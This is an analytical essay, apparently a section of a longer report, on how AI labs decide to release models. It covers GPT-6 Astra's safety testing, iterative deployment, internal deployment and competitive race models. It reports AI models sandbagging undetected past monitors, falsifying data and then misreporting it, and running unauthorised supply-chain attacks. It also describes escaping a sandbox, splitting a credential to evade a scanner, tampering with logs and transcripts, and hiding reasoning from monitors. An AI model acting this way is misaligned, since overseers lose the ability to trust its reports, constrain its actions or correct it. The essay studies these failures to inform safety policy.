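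Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better. In OpenAI's simulated sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside harmless-looking text, so misconduct that takes a lot of thought should still be visible.

The most worrying result was that a monitor built to detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, missed most of Astra's. OpenAI told both models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, the monitor, which reads the chain of thought, caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. It caught none of Astra's on a set of coding tasks. The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice,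 which also looks at actions, caught almost none of either model's errors on the knowledge questions. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

This matters more for some of Astra's ratings than for others. Astra's cyber rating is already at the top of the scale, so hidden hacking ability couldn't have lowered it. But OpenAI also rated Astra below Critical for biological weapons and below High for speeding up AI research. The biological rating relied on four tests in which Astra scored below the danger threshold (0.528 against 0.600 on one of them), and a model that was holding back would also score low. OpenAI had to tell Astra to sandbag in its experiments, so they showed that it can sandbag but not that it tends to. However, a company that can't detect sandbagging has trouble ruling out that tendency.

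OpenAI revised the alignment part of the card on September 9, when it was already making Astra available to paying customers. It expanded the limitations and clarified which tests it had written after training. It also explained that it had designed the decoy test after the Hugging Face break-in, and that it had penalised cheating in general but had not trained Astra on decoys like those in the test. It removed a chart comparing how often models reasoned about being graded or monitored, and added examples of such reasoning. The change log lists no revised alignment scores for that day, but readers in the first six days had less information for judging what a score of zero meant.

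### What outside testers found

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had access to a nearly finished version of Astra for three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. After falsifying data in some runs, Astra repeated the false claims to a human or failed to correct them when questioned.

From an observed rate of 17 in 10,000, ordinary statistics would put the true rate for that task between about 0.1% and 0.3%. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the testing period was short and Astra often wrote that it thought it was being tested. It wrote this in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting.

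AISI's results also cast doubt on how far monitors could rely on Astra's written reasoning. AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra had a 50% chance of solving competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the estimate for Astra too high. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it ran out of time to finish its monitorability tests on longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

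AISI also tested whether Astra would attack outsiders during a difficult hacking exercise. Other language models simulated the whole environment, including the internet, so no attack could do real harm. Astra sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks, tampering with software that other people's programs depend on. It often asked for permission first, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

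Published figures for how often these attacks happened differ. The system card gives 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). A higher figure, 29.2%, appeared after AISI published its own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), on September 28. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, presents it as the share of simulations with such attacks.

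The gap between 12% and 29.2% is too large to be chance, since 60 of 499 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 15%. The higher figure is probably not a correction, because OpenAI updated the card on September 29 and left the figure of 60 unchanged. AISI had said it was running follow-up experiments, so the 29.2% may come from further runs or from a broader definition of an attack. The 12% should be quoted only for the version of the exercise with unclear instructions.

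AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's decoy test had found the opposite for Astra and Sol, with an attack rate of zero for Astra and around half for Sol. OpenAI had planted two decoy services next to a hacking task, while AISI's exercise gave the model what looked like an open internet connection. Astra had apparently learned to resist the decoys better than the internet connection, and it did much better when the limits were explicit.

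One weakness of AISI's results is that Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and sometimes spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the results are much less alarming. But AISI pointed out that models from other labs had wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their limits.

### The arguments over releasing Astra

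OpenAI mainly argued that a model's underlying alignment matters more than anyone's ability to monitor it. Astra had respected restrictions more often than Sol in OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI wrote that these results made it confident about a public release despite the drop in monitorability. Most of the bad monitoring results came from experiments in which OpenAI had told Astra to misbehave or hide. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also stressed that the company was extending its monitoring for misconduct to all public use in which Astra operates tools, which takes significant computing power. The release would also help defenders, because a model that finds flaws can help people repair them.

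This argument has some merit, because a safer replacement can reduce harm even if it is far from perfect. If OpenAI had held Astra back, customers would have kept using Sol, which in OpenAI's own tests was much more likely than Astra to ignore a warning or cause damage in office work.

Critics did not think the tests could support such broad claims. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a review on the online forum LessWrong, praises the wider monitoring but objects to drawing general conclusions about alignment from counts of misconduct in everyday tasks. A model can behave well in thousands of coding sessions and still behave badly in a rare situation with much higher stakes. The review makes the same complaint about Anthropic.

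OpenAI's argument is also partly circular. The company accepted weaker monitoring because alignment tests went well, but it needs good monitoring to know whether a model behaved well in those tests for the right reasons. Apollo's finding that Astra often recognises tests makes this problem worse. OpenAI seems to see the problem. It wrote that it would not let monitoring weaken further beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, and promised to explain its approach in the coming months.

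### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, and at writing. On September 28 Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to drop it in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. In the resulting article, Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two areas:

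- Deception: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done.
- Permission, which OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it pushed ahead without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Jain also said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The two may be connected, because a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks but will also run into more that somebody put there on purpose.

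News organisations disagreed about how final the decision was. The Associated Press called it a delay, while AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, thought a later launch was still possible. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models instead, and later released GPT-6.2 Astra.

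OpenAI kept launching other products. It had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. On September 29, the day after the cancellation, it added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

### A rule that would explain both decisions

Jain described OpenAI's standard as "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". A fixed standard could explain both decisions if Astra met it and GPT-6.1 did not. But OpenAI has not said what rate of deception or unauthorised action would cause a model to fail, so outsiders cannot check whether this explanation is correct.

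OpenAI's disclosures fit a simpler rule, which is to release a new model if it behaves better than the last one. OpenAI defended Astra mainly by comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Jain explained the cancellation by comparing GPT-6.1 with Astra. The rule would also explain the dots launch. OpenAI was willing to let Astra run continuously even though Astra sometimes acted without permission, but would not replace it with a model that did so more often.

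Such a rule stops a company from releasing a model that behaves worse than its last one, but the standard depends heavily on which model came before. For example, if Sol misbehaved 20% of the time on some test, Astra 3% and GPT-6.1 6%, OpenAI would release Astra and cancel GPT-6.1. But if it had finished GPT-6.1 before Astra, it would have compared the 6% with Sol's 20% and released GPT-6.1 as a great improvement. The rule also doesn't establish whether 3% is safe enough.

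The rule also needs an exception, because OpenAI released Astra even though it was less monitorable than Sol. The full rule would be that a new model must not behave worse in tests but may be less monitorable, up to some limit. That fits OpenAI's belief that alignment matters most. But this rule is risky, because it favours models that do well in tests while allowing the company to become less able to tell why.

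Circumstances may have mattered as much as any rule. In the week before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI's president was expected at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement, and Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown. Dropping GPT-6.1 also probably cost OpenAI less than dropping Astra would have, because it already had a new flagship model to sell. Two decisions are too few to tell these explanations apart.

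### Was the release of Astra premature?

OpenAI handled timing better than in most of the earlier cases. It delayed the model to do more testing and published the system card on launch day. Outside testing was less complete, since Apollo had only three days and AISI did not finish its monitorability tests. Astra therefore partly meets the timing criterion for a premature release, if the planned testing includes outside testing.

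Astra clearly meets the knowledge test, because OpenAI admitted that it probably could not reliably catch the model deliberately underperforming, and it had no solution when it released Astra. The Critical rating alone would not meet the test, since OpenAI had built safeguards against that danger and judged them sufficient. The public knows about the detection problem only because OpenAI ran the experiments and published the results.

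Astra does not meet the outcome test, because OpenAI did not withdraw it. But in November the company reported that Astra had been quietly underperforming on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). Some of the underperformance may have been a side effect of training Astra to refuse requests for help with hacking, which can look very similar to red-teaming. Before the release, AISI checked whether Astra would sabotage safety research without being told to, and found no cases.

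## What is the case for releasing early and learning from use?

Supporters of iterative deployment argue that labs cannot learn enough about a model by testing it in advance, so labs should release models in steps, watch what goes wrong and improve the safeguards each time. They expect surprises like GPT-6 Astra's quiet underperformance on safety research, which OpenAI reported only after the release.

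### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI gave its reasons for releasing early in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a March 2025 statement. The argument depends on four claims: a lab cannot foresee every use through testing, it learns from small failures how to prevent larger ones, society needs time to adapt, and each model resembles the one before it.

The easiest claim to defend is that real use reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI began giving developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and after about two years it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Real use had also exposed limits in its tests.

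Simple arithmetic also supports a small release before a large one, though not a quick public launch. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses can easily fail to appear in 1,000 trials. If the lab then lets a small group use the model 10,000 times, the chance that the fault stays hidden falls to about 1 in 22,000, with about ten failures along the way. A release to everyone would also reveal the fault, but would cause about 1,000 failures by the millionth use.

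A lab learns from small failures only if somebody notices them and acts. OpenAI did so after a GPT-4o update flattered users, but Microsoft apparently did not with Bing, despite an early complaint from India.

OpenAI counts it as an advantage that models have become more useful gradually, because this gives society time to adapt to each improvement while it is still modest. A school that saw clumsy AI essays in 2022 had some time to rethink homework before the essays got good. But a release can also shorten the time society has to adapt. The blogger thezvi points out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the launch of ChatGPT set off a race to spend on AI, which helped bring the next models sooner.

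Much of the case for early release depends on the claim that each model resembles the last. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, lessons from today's model will mostly apply to the next one, and a slightly more capable model should be able to do only slightly more damage when it fails. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

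In its statement, OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive, and acknowledges that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits. In that case, OpenAI might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only things the model helped make.

### What a long-running model taught OpenAI

OpenAI's best example comes from a model it had not released. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the model, which could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff used it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it.

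In one internal test, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system. The contest's instructions required entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then uploaded its work.

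Another time, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. It said, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A control that approves or blocks one action at a time can miss this, because each step may look acceptable on its own.

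OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this behaviour. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to do better. It added a monitor that followed each task from start to finish and could pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access.

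This is good evidence that use exposes faults that tests miss, and that a lab can learn from them. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker, because OpenAI published no detection rates and the replays did not reproduce the original sessions exactly. The episode also gives little support for early public release, because OpenAI learned all of this from a few people and some internal tests, in conditions where it could switch the model off.

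It also did not show that OpenAI had its unreleased models under control. On July 20 the company wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. The week before that statement, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation were attacking Hugging Face.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI had tried a cautious release in stages long before ChatGPT. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. It held back the full model because it feared misuse, and gave some news organisations a demonstration version. Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety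 history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI later released a partial version, and the full model some months after that. The widespread misuse that OpenAI had feared did not occur.

In the March 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed this caution to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. It argued that people who expect a sudden jump have to practise for it by treating weak systems as if they were much more dangerous than they look.

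Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had left the year before, objected that this rewrote history. He had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2 and said nobody had based the decision on a belief in sudden jumps. He said OpenAI had already practiced iterative deployment by releasing the model in steps and sharing what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution.

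Brundage seems to be right about the history. He was defending his own work, but the stepwise release is documented and fits OpenAI's description of iterative deployment. OpenAI also seems to have softened the passage after publishing it. In the version that thezvi quoted, the company called the caution "disproportionate" and wrote that it "didn't release the model." In the current version, it refers to "outsized caution" and says it "initially" did not release the model.

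His larger worry was about the burden of proof. He thought that, under the statement, concerns counted as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and the company should otherwise "just keep shipping." One lab might release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, while another might hold it back until someone shows that it is safe enough. The two labs will make the same decision when the evidence is clear, but with a partly understood model it often isn't, and the decision then depends on who has the burden of proof.

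The lesson people draw from GPT-2 affects where they put that burden. If the model had a 10% chance of causing serious harm, holding it back for a few months might have been sensible, even though nine times out of ten the caution would have looked silly afterwards. A harmless outcome is some evidence that the danger was small, but one case is not enough to distinguish a 10% risk from no risk.

OpenAI has not behaved quite as Brundage feared. The same statement says that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, and in 2026 the company delayed Astra and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra before either model had harmed the public. But it released Astra after admitting that it probably could not reliably detect when a model was deliberately underperforming.

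### Robinson's case against trial and error

In *The Atlantic* in October 2026, David Robinson explained why he had left OpenAI after three and a half years, criticising a system he had helped to build. He had led the writing of the safety reports for the company's major launches. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, adds that he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the reports for 12 frontier releases.

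Robinson agreed that OpenAI had done well by trial and error. But he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures," and that the failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

A lab could learn from every failure and still become more dangerous. Suppose each generation of models causes half as many serious failures as the last, but each failure does four times as much damage. Total damage doubles with every generation. After five generations it is 32 times as high, while the number of serious failures has fallen by 97%. Managers who tracked only the number of failures would think early release was working.

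Whether this is happening depends on how quickly learning reduces failures and how quickly growing capability makes them more harmful. Nobody has good figures for either. Robinson's evidence was mostly from the summer of 2026, and his main example was the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Chinese account, he also described a later failure, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, in which a monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

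Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). A plant's designers assume that someone will eventually press the wrong button, and build it so that one mistake cannot cause a meltdown. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI had already claimed to borrow layered defences from aerospace and nuclear power. Robinson replied, in effect, that the company lacked the people to do it. According to the Chinese account, he wrote that he had never knowingly met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wanted labs to wait to build much stronger models until they had developed ways to ensure that models behave safely when unwatched.

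Layered safeguards work well when they fail for different reasons. If three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, together they miss only one in 1,000. If the same trick defeats all of them, they miss one in ten, no better than a single safeguard. The comparison with nuclear plants is difficult here because a reactor does not search for gaps in its containment, while OpenAI's long-running model did something close to that when it looked for holes in its sandbox. Nuclear engineers also understand the physics of a reactor far better than any lab understands its models. AI companies could adopt the nuclear industry's staffing, slow planning and automatic shutdowns fairly soon, but they could not yet do the kind of calculations that nuclear engineers do.

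OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*. Most of these measures are repairs made after failures, and Robinson objected to relying on such repairs. The promise about capability comes closer to answering him. To keep it, OpenAI would have to know in advance roughly how capable its next model will be and how much capability it can safely manage.

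### When a failure is too large or too fast to learn from

Some of the four claims hold up better than others when a single failure could be catastrophic. Tests still cannot foresee every use, but this no longer favours release. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, companies should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that has long warned of this danger. A lab can settle its doubts by trying a model out if the worst result is ten bad answers, but the same doubts are a reason to hold back if the result could be catastrophic.

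The first problem is with the claim about small failures, which assumes that failures will be small and that a lab can undo them. The contest upload shows how quickly a failure can become impossible to undo. OpenAI soon withdrew the upload, but other entrants had already seen the model's method for training more efficiently, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One entrant, Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, adopted the method and credited OpenAI's entry. This did no harm because the method was only a better way to train a small model. If the upload had contained instructions for a weapon or a working cyberattack, OpenAI would have withdrawn it too late.

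How a company releases a model matters as much as when. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can cut off access, though it cannot recall what people have already got from it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. thezvi accepts much more aggressive experiments when the company can cut off access than when it publishes the weights. He also argues that iterative deployment is worthwhile only if the company uses it partly to work out when to stop.

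Time to adapt helps with changes that unfold over months, such as a rise in AI-written fraud, but not with an attack that ends before anyone responds. A limited release can still help against such attacks by giving defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws, so they can repair some of the flaws before attackers get the model. OpenAI did something like this when it initially limited the use of Astra for advanced security work to a small group.

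The claim that each model resembles the last is the hardest to judge, because a model can improve smoothly on average and still jump in one dangerous skill. Astra, for example, was far better than its predecessor at exploiting recent browser flaws. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's releases would be that similar. A lab could make its releases more similar by releasing smaller improvements, but it would also have to stop when one turned out larger than planned.

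### Would it be safer to keep models inside the company?

If public failures are too dangerous, a lab could try to learn from internal deployment alone, with fewer users and more control over them. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model shows that this can work. But the break-in at Hugging Face shows that an unreleased model can still do damage outside the lab.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

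METR, which evaluates frontier models, investigated the agents' behavior with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every exercise. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

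OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal the answers, The Decoder reported at the time. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the exercises were scored. The difference matters for learning from the failure. OpenAI could hide the answers better if the agents wanted to steal them, but that would have left the motive in place if they already had a way to get the answers and were worried about the scoring. METR had already urged companies to log such incidents and look for the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent investigators.

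The investigation was limited to six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on July 7 to 13, although some of the activity fell outside that week. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Agents had also spoofed 7% of the transcripts METR examined, so a lab cannot assume its own records show what happened.

By November, people at both OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep their strongest models internal. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. The most advanced ones sometimes hid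 their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

The sources were anonymous and the companies have not published the tests, so it is hard to tell how common these views are or how badly the models behaved. But the report fits what OpenAI had disclosed about Astra's shorter and less revealing reasoning.

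OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. It also said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic's point is hard to dispute after the Hugging Face break-in. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, went further in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*). Speaking as a private citizen, he argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to control. He also warned that China could steal such a system if the labs did not protect their weights and research secrets. After a theft, a lab that noticed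 its own models misbehaving would no longer have the option of slowing down.

Keeping a model inside the company also has safety risks. A smaller group of users will find fewer rare faults, and outside researchers will find none unless the company gives them access. The public gets less warning of what the technology can do, while the company's staff can use abilities that nobody else has.

A company has options between releasing a model and withholding it entirely. It can give outside testers access without selling the model, or publish the model's results and keep the model private. An Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and readers can study the proof without using the model. Keeping a model private avoids the dangers of public access, but it does not stop the model from escaping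 its sandbox during training or testing.

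## How does competition affect testing time and release dates?

A lab that delays a model for another month of testing may lose customers, investors or its place among the leading labs, because its rivals keep working. Its decision therefore depends partly on how careful it expects the other labs to be. Researchers have explained how this pressure could lead labs to cut testing even when all of them would prefer not to. It is harder to show that competition has shortened the testing of any particular model.

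### A race between two labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. A team can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. If the winner took too few, there may be a disaster, which is just as bad for the careful teams. How much safety the teams give up depends on how much they mind losing, which is called enmity, or *e*, in the model. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

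Suppose two equally capable labs must each choose between testing carefully and rushing. The chance of avoiding a disaster is 95% if the winner tested carefully and 80% if it rushed. If both labs make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but if only one rushes, it always wins. Without a disaster, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

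| Choices | Average payoff | With *e* = 0.2 | With *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test carefully | 0.95 × (1 − *e*/2) each | 0.855 | 0.475 |
| Both rush | 0.80 × (1 − *e*/2) each | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| One rushes: the lab that rushes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One rushes: the careful lab | 0.80 × (1 − *e*) | 0.64 | 0 |

If a lab expects its rival to rush, it does better by rushing too whenever *e* is above 0, because 0.80 × (1 − *e*/2) is then more than 0.80 × (1 − *e*). Being cautious wouldn't protect anyone, since the rival would win and its model would pose the danger. Both labs rushing is therefore stable, meaning neither can gain by changing its choice alone.

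If a lab expects its rival to be careful, it gets 0.95 × (1 − *e*/2) by being careful and 0.80 by rushing. Being careful is at least as good as rushing only if *e*, which is how much the lab minds losing, is no more than 2 × (1 − 0.80/0.95), or about 0.32. If *e* is higher, the lab will rush even against a careful rival.

Whatever the value of *e*, both labs do about 19% better if both are careful than if both rush. With *e* = 1 they rush anyway, which raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 20%. With *e* = 0.2 either outcome can last, depending on what each lab expects of the other, so an inspector who could assure each lab that the other was testing properly might be enough to keep both careful. With *e* = 1 each lab would want to rush even if it was sure that the other was careful, so an inspector would not be enough and they would need a rule that bound them both.

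The limit of 0.32 also depends on how much danger the labs think rushing adds. If they believed rushing lowered the chance of avoiding disaster to just 90%, both labs would stay careful only if *e* was about 0.11 or less. Nobody knows the true figure for a partly understood model, and executives who want to launch have a reason to believe the lower estimates of danger.

The full model allows any number of teams. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is small, a team can easily make up for low capability by choosing less safety.

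Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself, and one team lowers its safety slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But it also takes on more risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ = 1, two teams with *e* = 0.5 take every precaution. Two teams with *e* = 1 choose *s* = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams with *e* = 0.5 choose *s* = 0.4, and the chance is 60%.

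The race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if they learn how capable they are. If every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*, so it is more careful when it is far ahead than when a rival is close behind. Labs publish test scores when they launch models, so they know a good deal about one another's released models but much less about unreleased ones.

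### What the model leaves out

The model has one race and one winner, and cutting corners hurts a lab only if there is a disaster. Real labs release several AI models a year, and the lab that comes second can still sell its product. A bad release that falls far short of a disaster can also hurt a lab's reputation or force it to pay damages in court.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in which safe teams pay an extra cost and move more slowly. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others discover that a team has been unsafe. If they do, a safe rival gets the whole market. If they don't, the two teams share it in proportion to their speed. Suppose the unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast. If nobody discovers that it is unsafe, the safe team gets 40% of the market. Once the chance of discovery is above one in six,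 the safe team's average share is more than half, before subtracting the cost of its safety work. Outsiders often have trouble discovering how a lab tested a model. They learned about GPT-4o's one-week test because employees talked to a newspaper.

A company's reputation can also influence its competitors through hiring. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few recruits do so, he reports, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei gives no figures and has an obvious interest in making this claim, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry that competes hard for researchers.

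He also concedes that a company has more of this kind of influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, argues that the influence isn't worth the speedup. He thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, and that a company can set an example from second place.

Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability for damages is useful but not enough. Mowshowitz argues that companies' incentives would still differ from the public's. For example, a company cannot pay more than it has, so if one worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, others would bear at least $4 trillion of it.

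In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simplified race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or unsafe development and move one and a half steps. The unsafe choice paid more immediately, but it added to the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

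The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. The players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In further analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after an opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

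This fits the idea of a race, but the researchers had not planned these analyses. The effect of being ahead or behind was also statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. The players risked only their own winnings, while a disaster in the original race model hurts everyone.

### How much has testing time fallen?

The best-known evidence is an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, as summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the newspaper's findings to eight people familiar with the matter, who said the tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for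 GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called the change "reckless."

OpenAI rejected this description. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested it was not very fair to say that testing had been reduced. When asked about the story, the spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published that day. That document describes how OpenAI tests its models but does not establish how many days testers were getting.

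Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and their accounts fit an OpenAI representative's earlier statement that the GPT-4o schedule was "squeezed." But GPT-4 is hard to use as a comparison because it was a large jump in ability and its testers had to invent many of their methods. By 2025 OpenAI had automated many tests and was releasing smaller updates more often, so a few days could cover work that had once taken weeks. However, automation does little to speed up the investigation of odd results.

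Outside testers have also described being short of time. In April 2025 METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short period and expected that more effort would draw out better performance, so the test may have understated what the model could do. In 2026 Apollo Research had three days with a nearly finished version of GPT-6 Astra, even though OpenAI had delayed that model to do more testing. Competition may therefore not be the only reason for short access. A lab keeps changing a model until shortly before launch, so outsiders can't start testing the final version much earlier unless the lab schedules time for them.

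### Did a rival cause the rush?

City AM and the other summary both link the shorter tests to competition by noting that OpenAI was racing its rivals at the time. But OpenAI had been racing them for years, so the timing alone doesn't show that competition shortened the tests.

Labs launch models so often that many launches will fall close together by chance. If a lab's rivals make 24 notable launches a year at random times, about 63% of dates will fall within a week of at least one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card 20 days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Releases this close together would not be surprising even if neither company had paid attention to the other, though they could also mean that each felt pressure from the other.

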